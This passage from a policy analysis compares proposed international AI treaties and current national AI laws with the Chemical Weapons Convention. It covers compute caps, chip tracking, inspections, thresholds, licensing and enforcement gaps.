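3. **Application.** Before training begins, Canada reports the planned run and its estimated compute. It must also give the technical body's staff supervised access to all the training code and data.

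4. **Approval.** An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, must approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only methods on an international list. Either can refuse or demand changes.

5. **Training.** The technical body can ask for copies of the model as training proceeds. If the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour, it can order a pause.

6. **Testing.** The technical body may test the finished model. The results help it decide whether the thresholds are still low enough.

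7. **Breach.** Suppose the company secretly lets the run continue. On about day 46 it passes 10²⁴ operations. Once Canada finds out, it must stop the run and report it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval. The company's punishment depends on Canadian law.

8. **Dispute.** If Canada does nothing, any other party can complain. Canada has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The United States and China, acting together, can then require more monitoring, make Canada give up hardware or call for sanctions. In an extreme case they can recommend "protective actions", which may include sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes.

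Canada needs a law that makes the company register its chips, and 120 days is a short time to pass one unless parliament acts before the agreement takes effect. Legislative delays made the first American industry declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention about three years late.

The company's secrets would also have less protection than a chemical firm's. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the facility, but the technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. Both countries have companies that compete with the Canadian one. OPCW staff do not give other states information about a plant's output or customers. Scher and colleagues accept that verification might leak sensitive information, but consider this less dangerous than a race to build superintelligence.

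### Can a state find the chips?

The cap depends on each government knowing who owns AI chips. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and can probably find one with 10,000, but are unsure about 1,000. They expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find, but states would have to declare clusters as small as 17.

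They reply that a small hidden cluster is of limited use, because 16 chips would need two years to reach the banned level. But 90 hidden chips would need only a little over four months, and the Canadian company's 256 about six weeks. To find such clusters, other countries would have to rely on the host state's police, sales records and interviews with technicians, or on an employee willing to talk. The draft protects such informants and promises them asylum. It also allows challenge inspections, with access within 24 hours, but only if the United States and China both agree to each one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council votes to stop it.

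Critics might also fear that governments would abuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could do so, but argue that superintelligence would otherwise leave power with perhaps one to ten people. This reply would persuade only people who already think superintelligence is near. Scher and colleagues also propose narrow legal powers and multilateral controls as safeguards, which would be worth having whether or not superintelligence is near.

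One of the draft's technical assumptions is probably out of date. The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves. Its drafters warned that once models could do so, states would also have to control how people use them, which would require more intrusive monitoring. In November 2026 the British government said that AI development might soon involve "little or no human at all". If so, a state that counted only training operations would miss some of the most dangerous activity.

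### Certifying states instead of capping training

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international organisation that would set minimum standards for regulating AI and certify states, rather than companies, that met them. Certified states would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export AI chips and other inputs to them. Trager and colleagues call this jurisdictional certification, and compare it to the way international bodies check how states supervise airlines, ships and banks.

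Belfield applies the same idea to chips. The regulation that a state would need for certification would grow in stages:

- Companies first notify their government of very large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval before they start.
- They report how they protect their models from theft, and the government gradually sets stricter rules.
- Data centres send auditors anonymised reports of chip use, and inspectors later check that nobody has tampered with the chips.
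- Independent testers examine new models, and regulators may block a release.

An International AI Agency would monitor whether states enforce these rules. A government that wanted advanced chips for its companies would have a reason to regulate those companies. Similarly, chemical firms wanted their governments to join the Chemical Weapons Convention so that the firms could keep trading.

This pressure might fail if another country is willing to sell the chips, but Belfield argues that very few companies can make them. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers worldwide, whereas each of the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. That is a good reason to expect the threat to work on a country that imports its chips. It would work much less well on the United States, where Nvidia, the company that designs most AI chips,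 is based, or on China, which is building its own supply chain. If the agency refused to certify either of them, the other members would have little to withhold.

Certification could also become a formality, because a state can report a licensing system that falls short of the rules, as some parties to the Montreal Protocol have done. The audits therefore matter more than the certificate, since an AI agency that read a state's laws without testing their enforcement could miss such failures.

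Belfield concedes that the plan makes much less sense if developers find ways to train powerful models with less compute or across many small sites. Belfield also expects the institutions to take years or decades to build.

### Changing the thresholds

Any fixed compute threshold will allow more capable models as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² operations could match one of 10²⁴ after a little over four years. A company could then use 16 undeclared chips to train, in about a week, a model as capable as those the agreement was written to ban. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. Its drafters say they dislike restricting science, but that capping compute alone would let AI keep advancing through research.

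The drafts differ on who could lower a threshold. Miotti would have all the parties review the ban's threshold at least once a year in Geneva. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. The faster procedure suits AI better, but it would give the other parties no vote on a rule that binds their companies. India and Indonesia made the same objection to Resolution 1540.

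National law could slow either procedure, as it has with the 2020 changes to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. Where a country's constitution allows it, an AI statute could avoid that delay by referring to the international threshold in force at the time instead of copying the number.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers when states should raise the cap or end it. None of the treaties in Finke's survey, which range from naval limits in 1922 to the Paris climate agreement, specifies the conditions under which it would end because it had done its job. For AI, Finke weighs several possible tests:

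- A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies could spend the last years preparing to race.
- A long period without AI accidents would be reassuring, but it would show little about more powerful models. Someone who wanted the cap to stay could also cause an accident on purpose.
- A council of experts could judge whether AI had become safe enough, but governments might not accept its view.

Finke would set the cap first and the conditions for lifting it later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke requires their consent so that the conditions are neither too strict nor too lax. But a state that wants the cap to end would then have a reason to reject every proposal and refuse an extension. Finke suggests letting a smaller group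 of parties decide if full agreement seems unlikely, which would reduce this problem.

A party could also leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened its interests. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, and members would need time to respond if an outsider began building one. At that speed, a departing state could have a new data centre ready on the day its obligations ended if it started when it gave notice. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice and would make the departing state hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Their terms are safer for the remaining members, but governments would probably be more willing to sign Finke's.

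### What governments are discussing

The Security Council legislated for every state in Resolution 1540, but neither of the draft treaties that set a cap asks it to do so for AI. Miotti's draft would have governments report suspected developers of highly dangerous AI to the Council, and the draft by Scher and colleagues lists an appeal to the Council among the steps to take before using force. But the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are based, could veto any action by the Council.

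Britain is seeking a less demanding agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be agreed during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
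- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of malicious users.

The second and third aims would require something of private companies, and a government could not guarantee either without the power to demand information and send in experts. But the announcement contains no compute threshold, licence or penalty, and for now companies' cooperation is voluntary. It also does not specify whether the compact would be legally binding. G20 agreements normally are not. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Those details may show whether the compact would give states any specific duties.

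Britain wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although some members of parliament are pressing for stronger oversight at home. Waiting could spare British companies from rules their foreign competitors do not face. But waiting also means Britain will be asking other governments to accept outside checks on developers before it has shown how such checks would work in its own law.

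Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which works by consensus, so either could block the compact or insist on weaker wording.

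## What national laws already require of AI developers

Britain would need a new law before it could make AI companies do what the Manchester Compact proposes. The European Union already has most of the powers it would need, and South Korea and two American states require some of what the compact proposes. States joining an AI treaty would therefore start from very different positions, as they did with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

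Most safety work by developers is still voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies had published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025, and that only a few jurisdictions were turning such practices into law.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market to document the model, inform the businesses that build on it and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company can try to rebut that presumption. Unless it succeeds, it must test the model (including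 by trying to defeat its safeguards), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

Under the Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, but it does not need a licence or other approval to train and release the model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

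The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access, during inspections, to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model) and the computers that run it. The Commission can ask for the same access that the company's own employees have, and make the company switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity. It may also appoint outside experts, after checking their ties to AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

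The law allows the Commission to see more than an OPCW inspector can. But these powers are only four months old, and having them does not guarantee that the AI Office has enough skilled staff to use them.

A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus changed the European Union's AI Act in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives as one reason that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, were not ready in time. Even with a detailed statute in place, the EU struggled to set up the offices to apply it.

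For model developers, the Omnibus strengthened some rules and weakened others. It expanded the AI Office's enforcement powers, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, and some companies now report incidents to that office instead of to national authorities. But Schwab and colleagues point out that it also removed the Commission's power to make a code of practice binding on everyone. The most detailed rules on testing models for loss of control, or for the ability to help someone make weapons, are in such a code, which binds only the companies that signed it.

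### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. A law that applied only when a model was sold could miss these models. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

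New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that legislators replaced the bill's original thresholds with California's two tiers. The Act's duties are also similar to California's. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* lists duties to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report incidents.

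New York's duty to file a disclosure statement comes closest to a licence. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current statement and payment of its share of the costs. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, the developer must name its main owners and three contacts, and a new office in the state's financial regulator can fine it $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement. Because the conditions are a form and a fee, this is closer to registering a business than to licensing a reactor. But it would give the state a list of developers to supervise, and many chemical weapons authorities had to build their own lists from nothing.

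For other violations, the maximum penalty is $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. In the EU, a developer with annual revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, so the American penalties are small for the companies they are meant to deter.

Neither law is secure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that in December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". If the United States joined an AI treaty, these state laws could help it comply, much as Pennsylvania's assault law can help it comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. For now, the federal government is trying to remove them, though it has no comparable statute of its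 own.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties, on assessing and managing risks, also start at 10²⁶ operations, but according to Schwab and colleagues, a model must also meet tests of whether it is state of the art and how severe its effects could be. The Act requires no licence and creates no channel for reporting serious incidents, although a draft rule that might add such a channel was out for consultation in July. The science ministry enforces the Act and promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000.

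These thresholds cover different models. GPT-4, for example, is above the European threshold and well below the Korean, Californian and New York ones. A treaty that set its own threshold would require at least some of these legislatures to amend their laws.

China's main rules, from 2023, apply to generative AI services offered to the public in China, regardless of how much compute was used in training. They do not cover research that a company keeps to itself. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must pass a security assessment and file the service's algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The regulator can order a provider to make corrections or suspend the service.

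This is formally a registration system, but an opinion piece from the James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that it has become a licensing system because the government can decide which AI products citizens use and what those products may say. The institute was warning Washington against vetting models, so it had a reason to stress the worst features of the Chinese system, but its description seems fair for public chatbots. However, the system mainly controls what a model says to the public, and a government could run it for years without learning whether a developer's unreleased model can write computer viruses.

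### Federal control without a licensing law

The United States has no federal statute on training or releasing advanced AI models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a "voluntary framework" under which companies give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that under section 3(c), nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing.

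What happened over the next few weeks looked much less voluntary:

1. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but Americans lost access as well. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.
2. On 26 June OpenAI, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term norm.
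3. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a general release.
4. In early August the administration reportedly completed the framework, but it did not publish it.

Adam Conner describes this sequence in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and argues that the steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. The government decides which models may come out, when, and who gets them first, and every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article for the legal site Lawfare, adds that the secrecy leaves even the list of covered models unclear. The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank that often criticizes President Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation, which is much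 friendlier to the administration, had made the same argument in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

"De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened in June and July. The objections to the term are mostly legal. Just Security, a legal website, argued that the June order rests on no statute that would allow compulsory permits, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt to require them. But the Commerce Department did not need the order to act against Anthropic, because export control law gave it separate powers. It is harder to say whether the term still describes the system, since outsiders cannot read the framework.

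The lack of a statute would matter more to a treaty partner than what the arrangement is called. A licensing law sets out who must apply, what test they must meet and how they can appeal. The American arrangement can stop a release within days, but another government could not check whether it complied with a treaty, and the next president could drop it. Conner also notes that outsiders do not know whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An agreement with international inspectors would need to resolve that question.

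The Commerce Department could cut off access to Fable because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose that control when they publish a model's weights.

Several proposals would give federal control a basis in law. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined broader legislation in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei's own company would be regulated under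 this proposal. The power to block training would go beyond current laws, which mostly deal with paperwork and release.

### Twenty middle powers

Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier AI developer, including Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and the EU. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for rules on assessing risks, testing models, banning uses and reporting incidents. When a complete search turned up no rule, they recorded that as a finding, so a blank in their data is stronger evidence that no rule exists than a blank in the 1540 matrix. They also read the laws instead of relying on governments' reports.

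One paper on twenty jurisdictions identified 382 relevant provisions, of which 85 (22 per cent) were in binding law. Ten of the jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own. Very few of the binding rules apply to the companies that build models. Only the EU and South Korea have economy-wide rules in force that require developers to assess risks. It is less clear how many jurisdictions require testing. According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU obliges developers to test their models, but the detailed findings include one article of the Korean Act among such obligations.

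EU law applies directly in France and Germany, so developers have binding duties in four of the twenty jurisdictions. The other sixteen would probably need new legislation to carry out a treaty duty to supervise developers. Britain, for example, has 12 binding provisions, but all are in laws on online safety and crime, and its AI Security Institute tests only models that companies choose to submit. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would bind developers, but none has passed.

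A state's lack of a licensing law for Schedule 1 chemicals matters less if nobody there would need a licence. But an AI company can move more easily than a chemical plant, and it might choose a state because that state has no rules.

The study acknowledges several limits. Its jurisdictions were chosen deliberately, so the percentages do not describe the world as a whole. Its categories come partly from the EU's own Act, which helps the EU score well. It also records what the texts require, not what officials do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so Japan, which has no binding provisions, may control its companies more tightly than the count suggests.

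### Which parts of a chemical-style system exist

| Element | Where it exists for AI | Main difference from the Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ban | EU, for certain uses and products | No ban on a general-purpose model because of what it can do or how much compute trained it |
| Licence | China in effect, for public services; United States informally, for some releases; New York requires a filing from 2027 | Nobody licenses the training itself |
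| Declaration | EU, California and China; New York from 2027 | Companies report to their regulator, and no state has to pass the data to an international body |
| Inspection | EU, since August 2026 | The inspectors work for the regulator, and no foreign state takes part |
| Penalty | EU, California, South Korea and China; New York from 2027 | Mostly fines and suspension orders, with no duty to make violations a crime |
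| Reach over nationals abroad | None based on nationality | The EU and South Korea cover foreign companies that serve their markets, but do not follow their own citizens overseas |

Legislators have largely avoided restricting AI development, even in the newest European ban. The AI Act has prohibited systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent since 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. But the Omnibus states that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. Schwab and colleagues found the same preference elsewhere. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 concerned how people use AI and only 24 concerned what a system can do. More than half did not specify who would notice a breach.

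The last row of the table may be the hardest to fill. The AI Act applies to companies both inside and outside the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), but only if they place a model on the European market. A French engineer who trained a dangerous model in a country without AI rules, and never offered it in Europe, would probably not break the Act. French criminal law would have to apply if the same engineer made nerve agent there.

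## How far the weapons precedents apply to AI developers

Researchers disagree about how much an AI treaty could borrow from weapons treaties. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied five international security arrangements and concluded that an AI agreement would need strong inspection powers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks the nuclear and chemical regimes as the strongest precedents for binding AI rules. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and found that most discussions of an "IAEA for AI" stress the differences: AI is software, it changes quickly, private companies lead its development, and governments do not agree on its risks. Hatz still finds the comparison useful because it can show which nuclear rules would fail for AI.

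Much of this work is about how states could check each other. Whether a government can control its own developers is a somewhat different question, and the answer depends on which feature of AI one compares with weapons.

### How many states need laws

The Chemical Weapons Convention depends on national laws almost everywhere, because a skilled chemist could make sarin in almost any country. But very few countries have the computers to train a leading AI model. In mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the United States owned about 75 per cent of the AI supercomputer capacity in its dataset and China 15 per cent. If both countries licensed their developers, the lack of a law in a country such as Tonga would matter much less for AI training than it does for chemical weapons.

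But finished models can cross borders easily, especially open-weight models, which anyone can download. In early 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The lag in hacking ability was six to seven months in October, according to its *Open-weight models* page. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks for about $1,000 each, according to the same page. Someone in a country with no AI law could do the same.

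The companies behind the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so licensing in China and the United States could cover most new releases. Licensing could not remove copies that people had already downloaded. The few states with leading developers therefore need licensing laws most, while every state needs a criminal law against misuse. More states would need licensing if developers elsewhere caught up. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

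### Counting chips and copies

A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Governments can count these facilities much as they count chemical plants. But a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

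A state can destroy a chemical weapons plant in front of inspectors. Scher and colleagues note that states have declared 97 such plants and verifiably destroyed most of them. No comparable procedure exists for an AI model. Ordinary training leaves copies on many machines, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

Model weights therefore resemble pathogens more than chemicals, since a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar comparison with the Biological Weapons Convention's verification problems. The Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people, yet according to Wasil and colleagues, it came to light only after a scientist defected in 1989. This casts some doubt on Barnett's suggestion that other countries might notice if a government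 recruited leading AI researchers for a secret project. Such a project may still be easier to detect than Biopreparat was, because it would need thousands of chips from a few foreign suppliers.

According to one of the studies that Hatz reviewed, checks on AI could become about as manageable as nuclear checks if they focus on hardware. That seems right for large training runs, and it is a reason to control chips and inspect big data centres before training starts. Criminal law would have to deal with the theft and copying of models afterwards.

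This approach would become much weaker if developers learned to train leading models across many small, hidden sites. Other states might then need something like the chemical convention's challenge inspections, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has taken place. A reliable way to prove that every copy of a model was gone would help, because states could then disarm as they do with chemical stockpiles.

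### Chemical lists and compute limits

A tonne of thiodiglycol makes as much mustard gas now as it did in 1997, but a fixed amount of training compute produces a better model each year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, a legislature would have to cut its compute threshold to a tenth every year to keep covering equally capable models. It would have to make the same cut every 40 months at the low end of the range, and every seven months at the high end. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found a median of about tenfold a year, but its individual estimates ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and it describes the method as quite unreliable.

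The European Union presumes that an AI model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. That presumption would apply to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but not to DeepSeek-V3.2, a more capable Chinese model from December 2025 that was trained with a fifth as much compute. GPT-4 scored 126 on Epoch AI's capability index, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.

Developers can also improve a model without another large training run. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Letting a model work longer on each problem can make it more capable. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the threshold regimes it examined attaches duties to the compute used to run a model, and concluded that training thresholds are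 useful only as a first screen.

Thresholds may last longer than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. If so, someone with a small hidden cluster benefits less than the average implies. However, Epoch AI cautions that the study extrapolated to large training runs from experiments about 100,000 times smaller.

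The people who draft AI agreements disagree on where to set a limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight proposals and found that only four gave numbers. The bans in those four start anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold range.

### A general purpose criterion for AI

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) offers an alternative to compute limits that resembles the chemical convention's general purpose criterion. It defines AI weaponization as the intentional use of AI to cause harm or gain an advantage in conflict, or an "objective immediate capability" to do so. The definition also covers systems that substantially help someone else cause harm. It does not depend on compute, partly because small systems can also be dangerous. Ukraine's army, for example, uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models.

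The intention test could work in a criminal law. Prosecutors could charge someone who trained a small model to guide an attack drone into a crowd, however little compute the training used. But the test would not cover a company that was merely careless.

The part about capability would cover that company, but it is too broad for a ban. Gupta and Reddie count the ability to find unknown software flaws as a weaponized capability, but security teams use the same ability to repair software. It would make more sense for a regulator to use a capability test to decide which models need a licence and what safeguards to require. But the test would still come after training, and developers could tune a model to do well on it, a risk that Gupta and Reddie acknowledge.

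The tests therefore suit different rules: compute for deciding who must file a declaration, capability for deciding who needs a licence, and purpose for deciding who has committed a crime. Regulators could rely much less on compute if they learned to predict a model's dangerous abilities before training. But they would have more reason to trust compute limits if experiments at modern scale confirmed that small developers gain little from better methods.

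### What companies and governments stand to lose

Chemical manufacturers supported a ban on weapons they did not sell, partly to protect their trade. But a limit on training would restrict AI developers' main product. Governments would also hesitate to impose one, because they rely on these companies for growth and defence. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) argues that a small number of firms make many of the decisions about what to build and when to release it, while much of the economy depends on their success.

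American export policy shows how easily such interests can prevail. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued rules on exporting advanced chips and model weights. Within four months it announced it would rescind them, citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomatic relations. In December 2025 the government approved sales of high-end Nvidia chips to selected Chinese customers under a revenue-sharing arrangement. Gupta and Reddie think the rules were easy to abandon because nobody had defined the harm they were meant to prevent.

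The best counterargument is that AI companies need common rules to protect them from each other. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if it could not show adequate safety measures. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering to Them*, reports that Anthropic reasoned such promises don't work unless competitors make them too. A binding rule for everyone would remove that problem. But Sofi also cites an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that Anthropic had done less to win stronger regulation than its own reasoning called for.

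The chemical bargain could still work for narrow bans. AI companies don't depend on helping people make nerve agents for their revenue, and Anthropic and OpenAI have advertised jobs for specialists to prevent such help. AI companies would probably accept a criminal ban on it and a licence condition requiring safeguards against it.

A cap on training would be much harder to leave to national regulators, because other countries would doubt that a government would enforce it against its own most valuable companies. This doubt is the strongest reason for direct international supervision. National regulators would look more dependable if several leading developers backed a specific bill that let officials block the developers' training runs, and still backed it when one of those runs was at stake.

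### Who understands the evidence

The OPCW has chemists who can check a company's claims about a chemical. According to Sofi, the OPCW has no power to make an AI company hand over its safety tests, even those on chemical weapons, and governments have no specialists with technical depth comparable to that of the companies' own.

All regulators depend on firms for facts, and chemical declarations consist largely of company data. A law can also give officials access to AI models, as the European Union's now does. But AI test results are harder to interpret than chemical declarations. A declaration of 12 tonnes is either right or wrong, while two competent testers can disagree about whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen.

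One solution comes from nuclear safety rules. Hatz describes a proposal to make AI developers show that certain risks are below a set level, as nuclear operators must. Officials could refuse permission if a company's case was weak. This favours licences over declarations. Gupta and Reddie also propose that a government standards body test models in a secure public facility, so that officials see more than what the company chooses to show them.

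Many countries could not hire enough testers, so a shared international team would probably serve them better than an understaffed office of their own. Developers' own declarations might be enough if independent testers with full access regularly reached the same conclusions.

### Years to legislate, months between models

Five years after states added chemicals to Schedule 1, the OPCW still could not confirm that the change had legal effect in most of those states. AI models improve substantially in much less time. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 on Epoch AI's index. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The 16-point gain is about twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, so a country that restrained its developers while waiting for a rival to pass a law could lose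 its lead before the law passed.

Governments can move faster in an emergency, as Japan did after the Tokyo subway attack. Chesterman argues that major changes to international institutions usually require a crisis. The IAEA, for example, was created after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Barnett recommends acting early because later control could become impossible, and nobody knows how many untracked chips or how capable a model it would take. But early rules can also be a mistake. Chesterman recalls that the United States fell behind in stem-cell research after restrictions in 2001. Tracking chips is a reasonable early step because it costs little compared with a ban and leaves later choices open. It can also begin with a few suppliers while legislatures work on licences. The case for tracking chips first would weaken if AI progress slowed markedly, or if many states showed they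 could pass and enforce AI laws within a year.

### Could a treaty rely less on national law?

The Baruch Plan, proposed in 1946, was the boldest alternative to national implementation. An international organisation would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear weapons and carried out all dangerous nuclear work itself. Hatz reports that the Soviet Union saw this as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Other countries could object in the same way to an AI agency run by the United States and China.

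The two leading states could also inspect each other. Under the first START treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, each side kept inspectors around the clock at some of the other's facilities, where they checked vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Such an arrangement doesn't require nearly 200 legislatures to act, but it can break down if relations between the two governments worsen. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia halted inspections under a successor treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation the next February, citing Western support for Ukraine.

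Direct supervision is more practical for AI than for chemicals, because there are fewer places to watch. The OPCW has to choose which of about 5,000 industrial sites to inspect, whereas an AI inspectorate could keep staff permanently at the data centres capable of the largest training runs. It would still need national laws to get its inspectors into private buildings and to punish companies that lied to them.

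Controls on chip suppliers could reach developers in some of the countries that never pass such laws. Barnett suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and offering them remote access to large data centres instead. New chips could also be designed to work only if they report their location. A developer in a country without AI rules would then depend on machines that another government could inspect. Gupta and Reddie warn that rationing compute in this way keeps poorer countries dependent on foreign companies. Rationing also would not stop anyone from running a downloaded model on chips they already own, so the user's country would still need a law against misuse.
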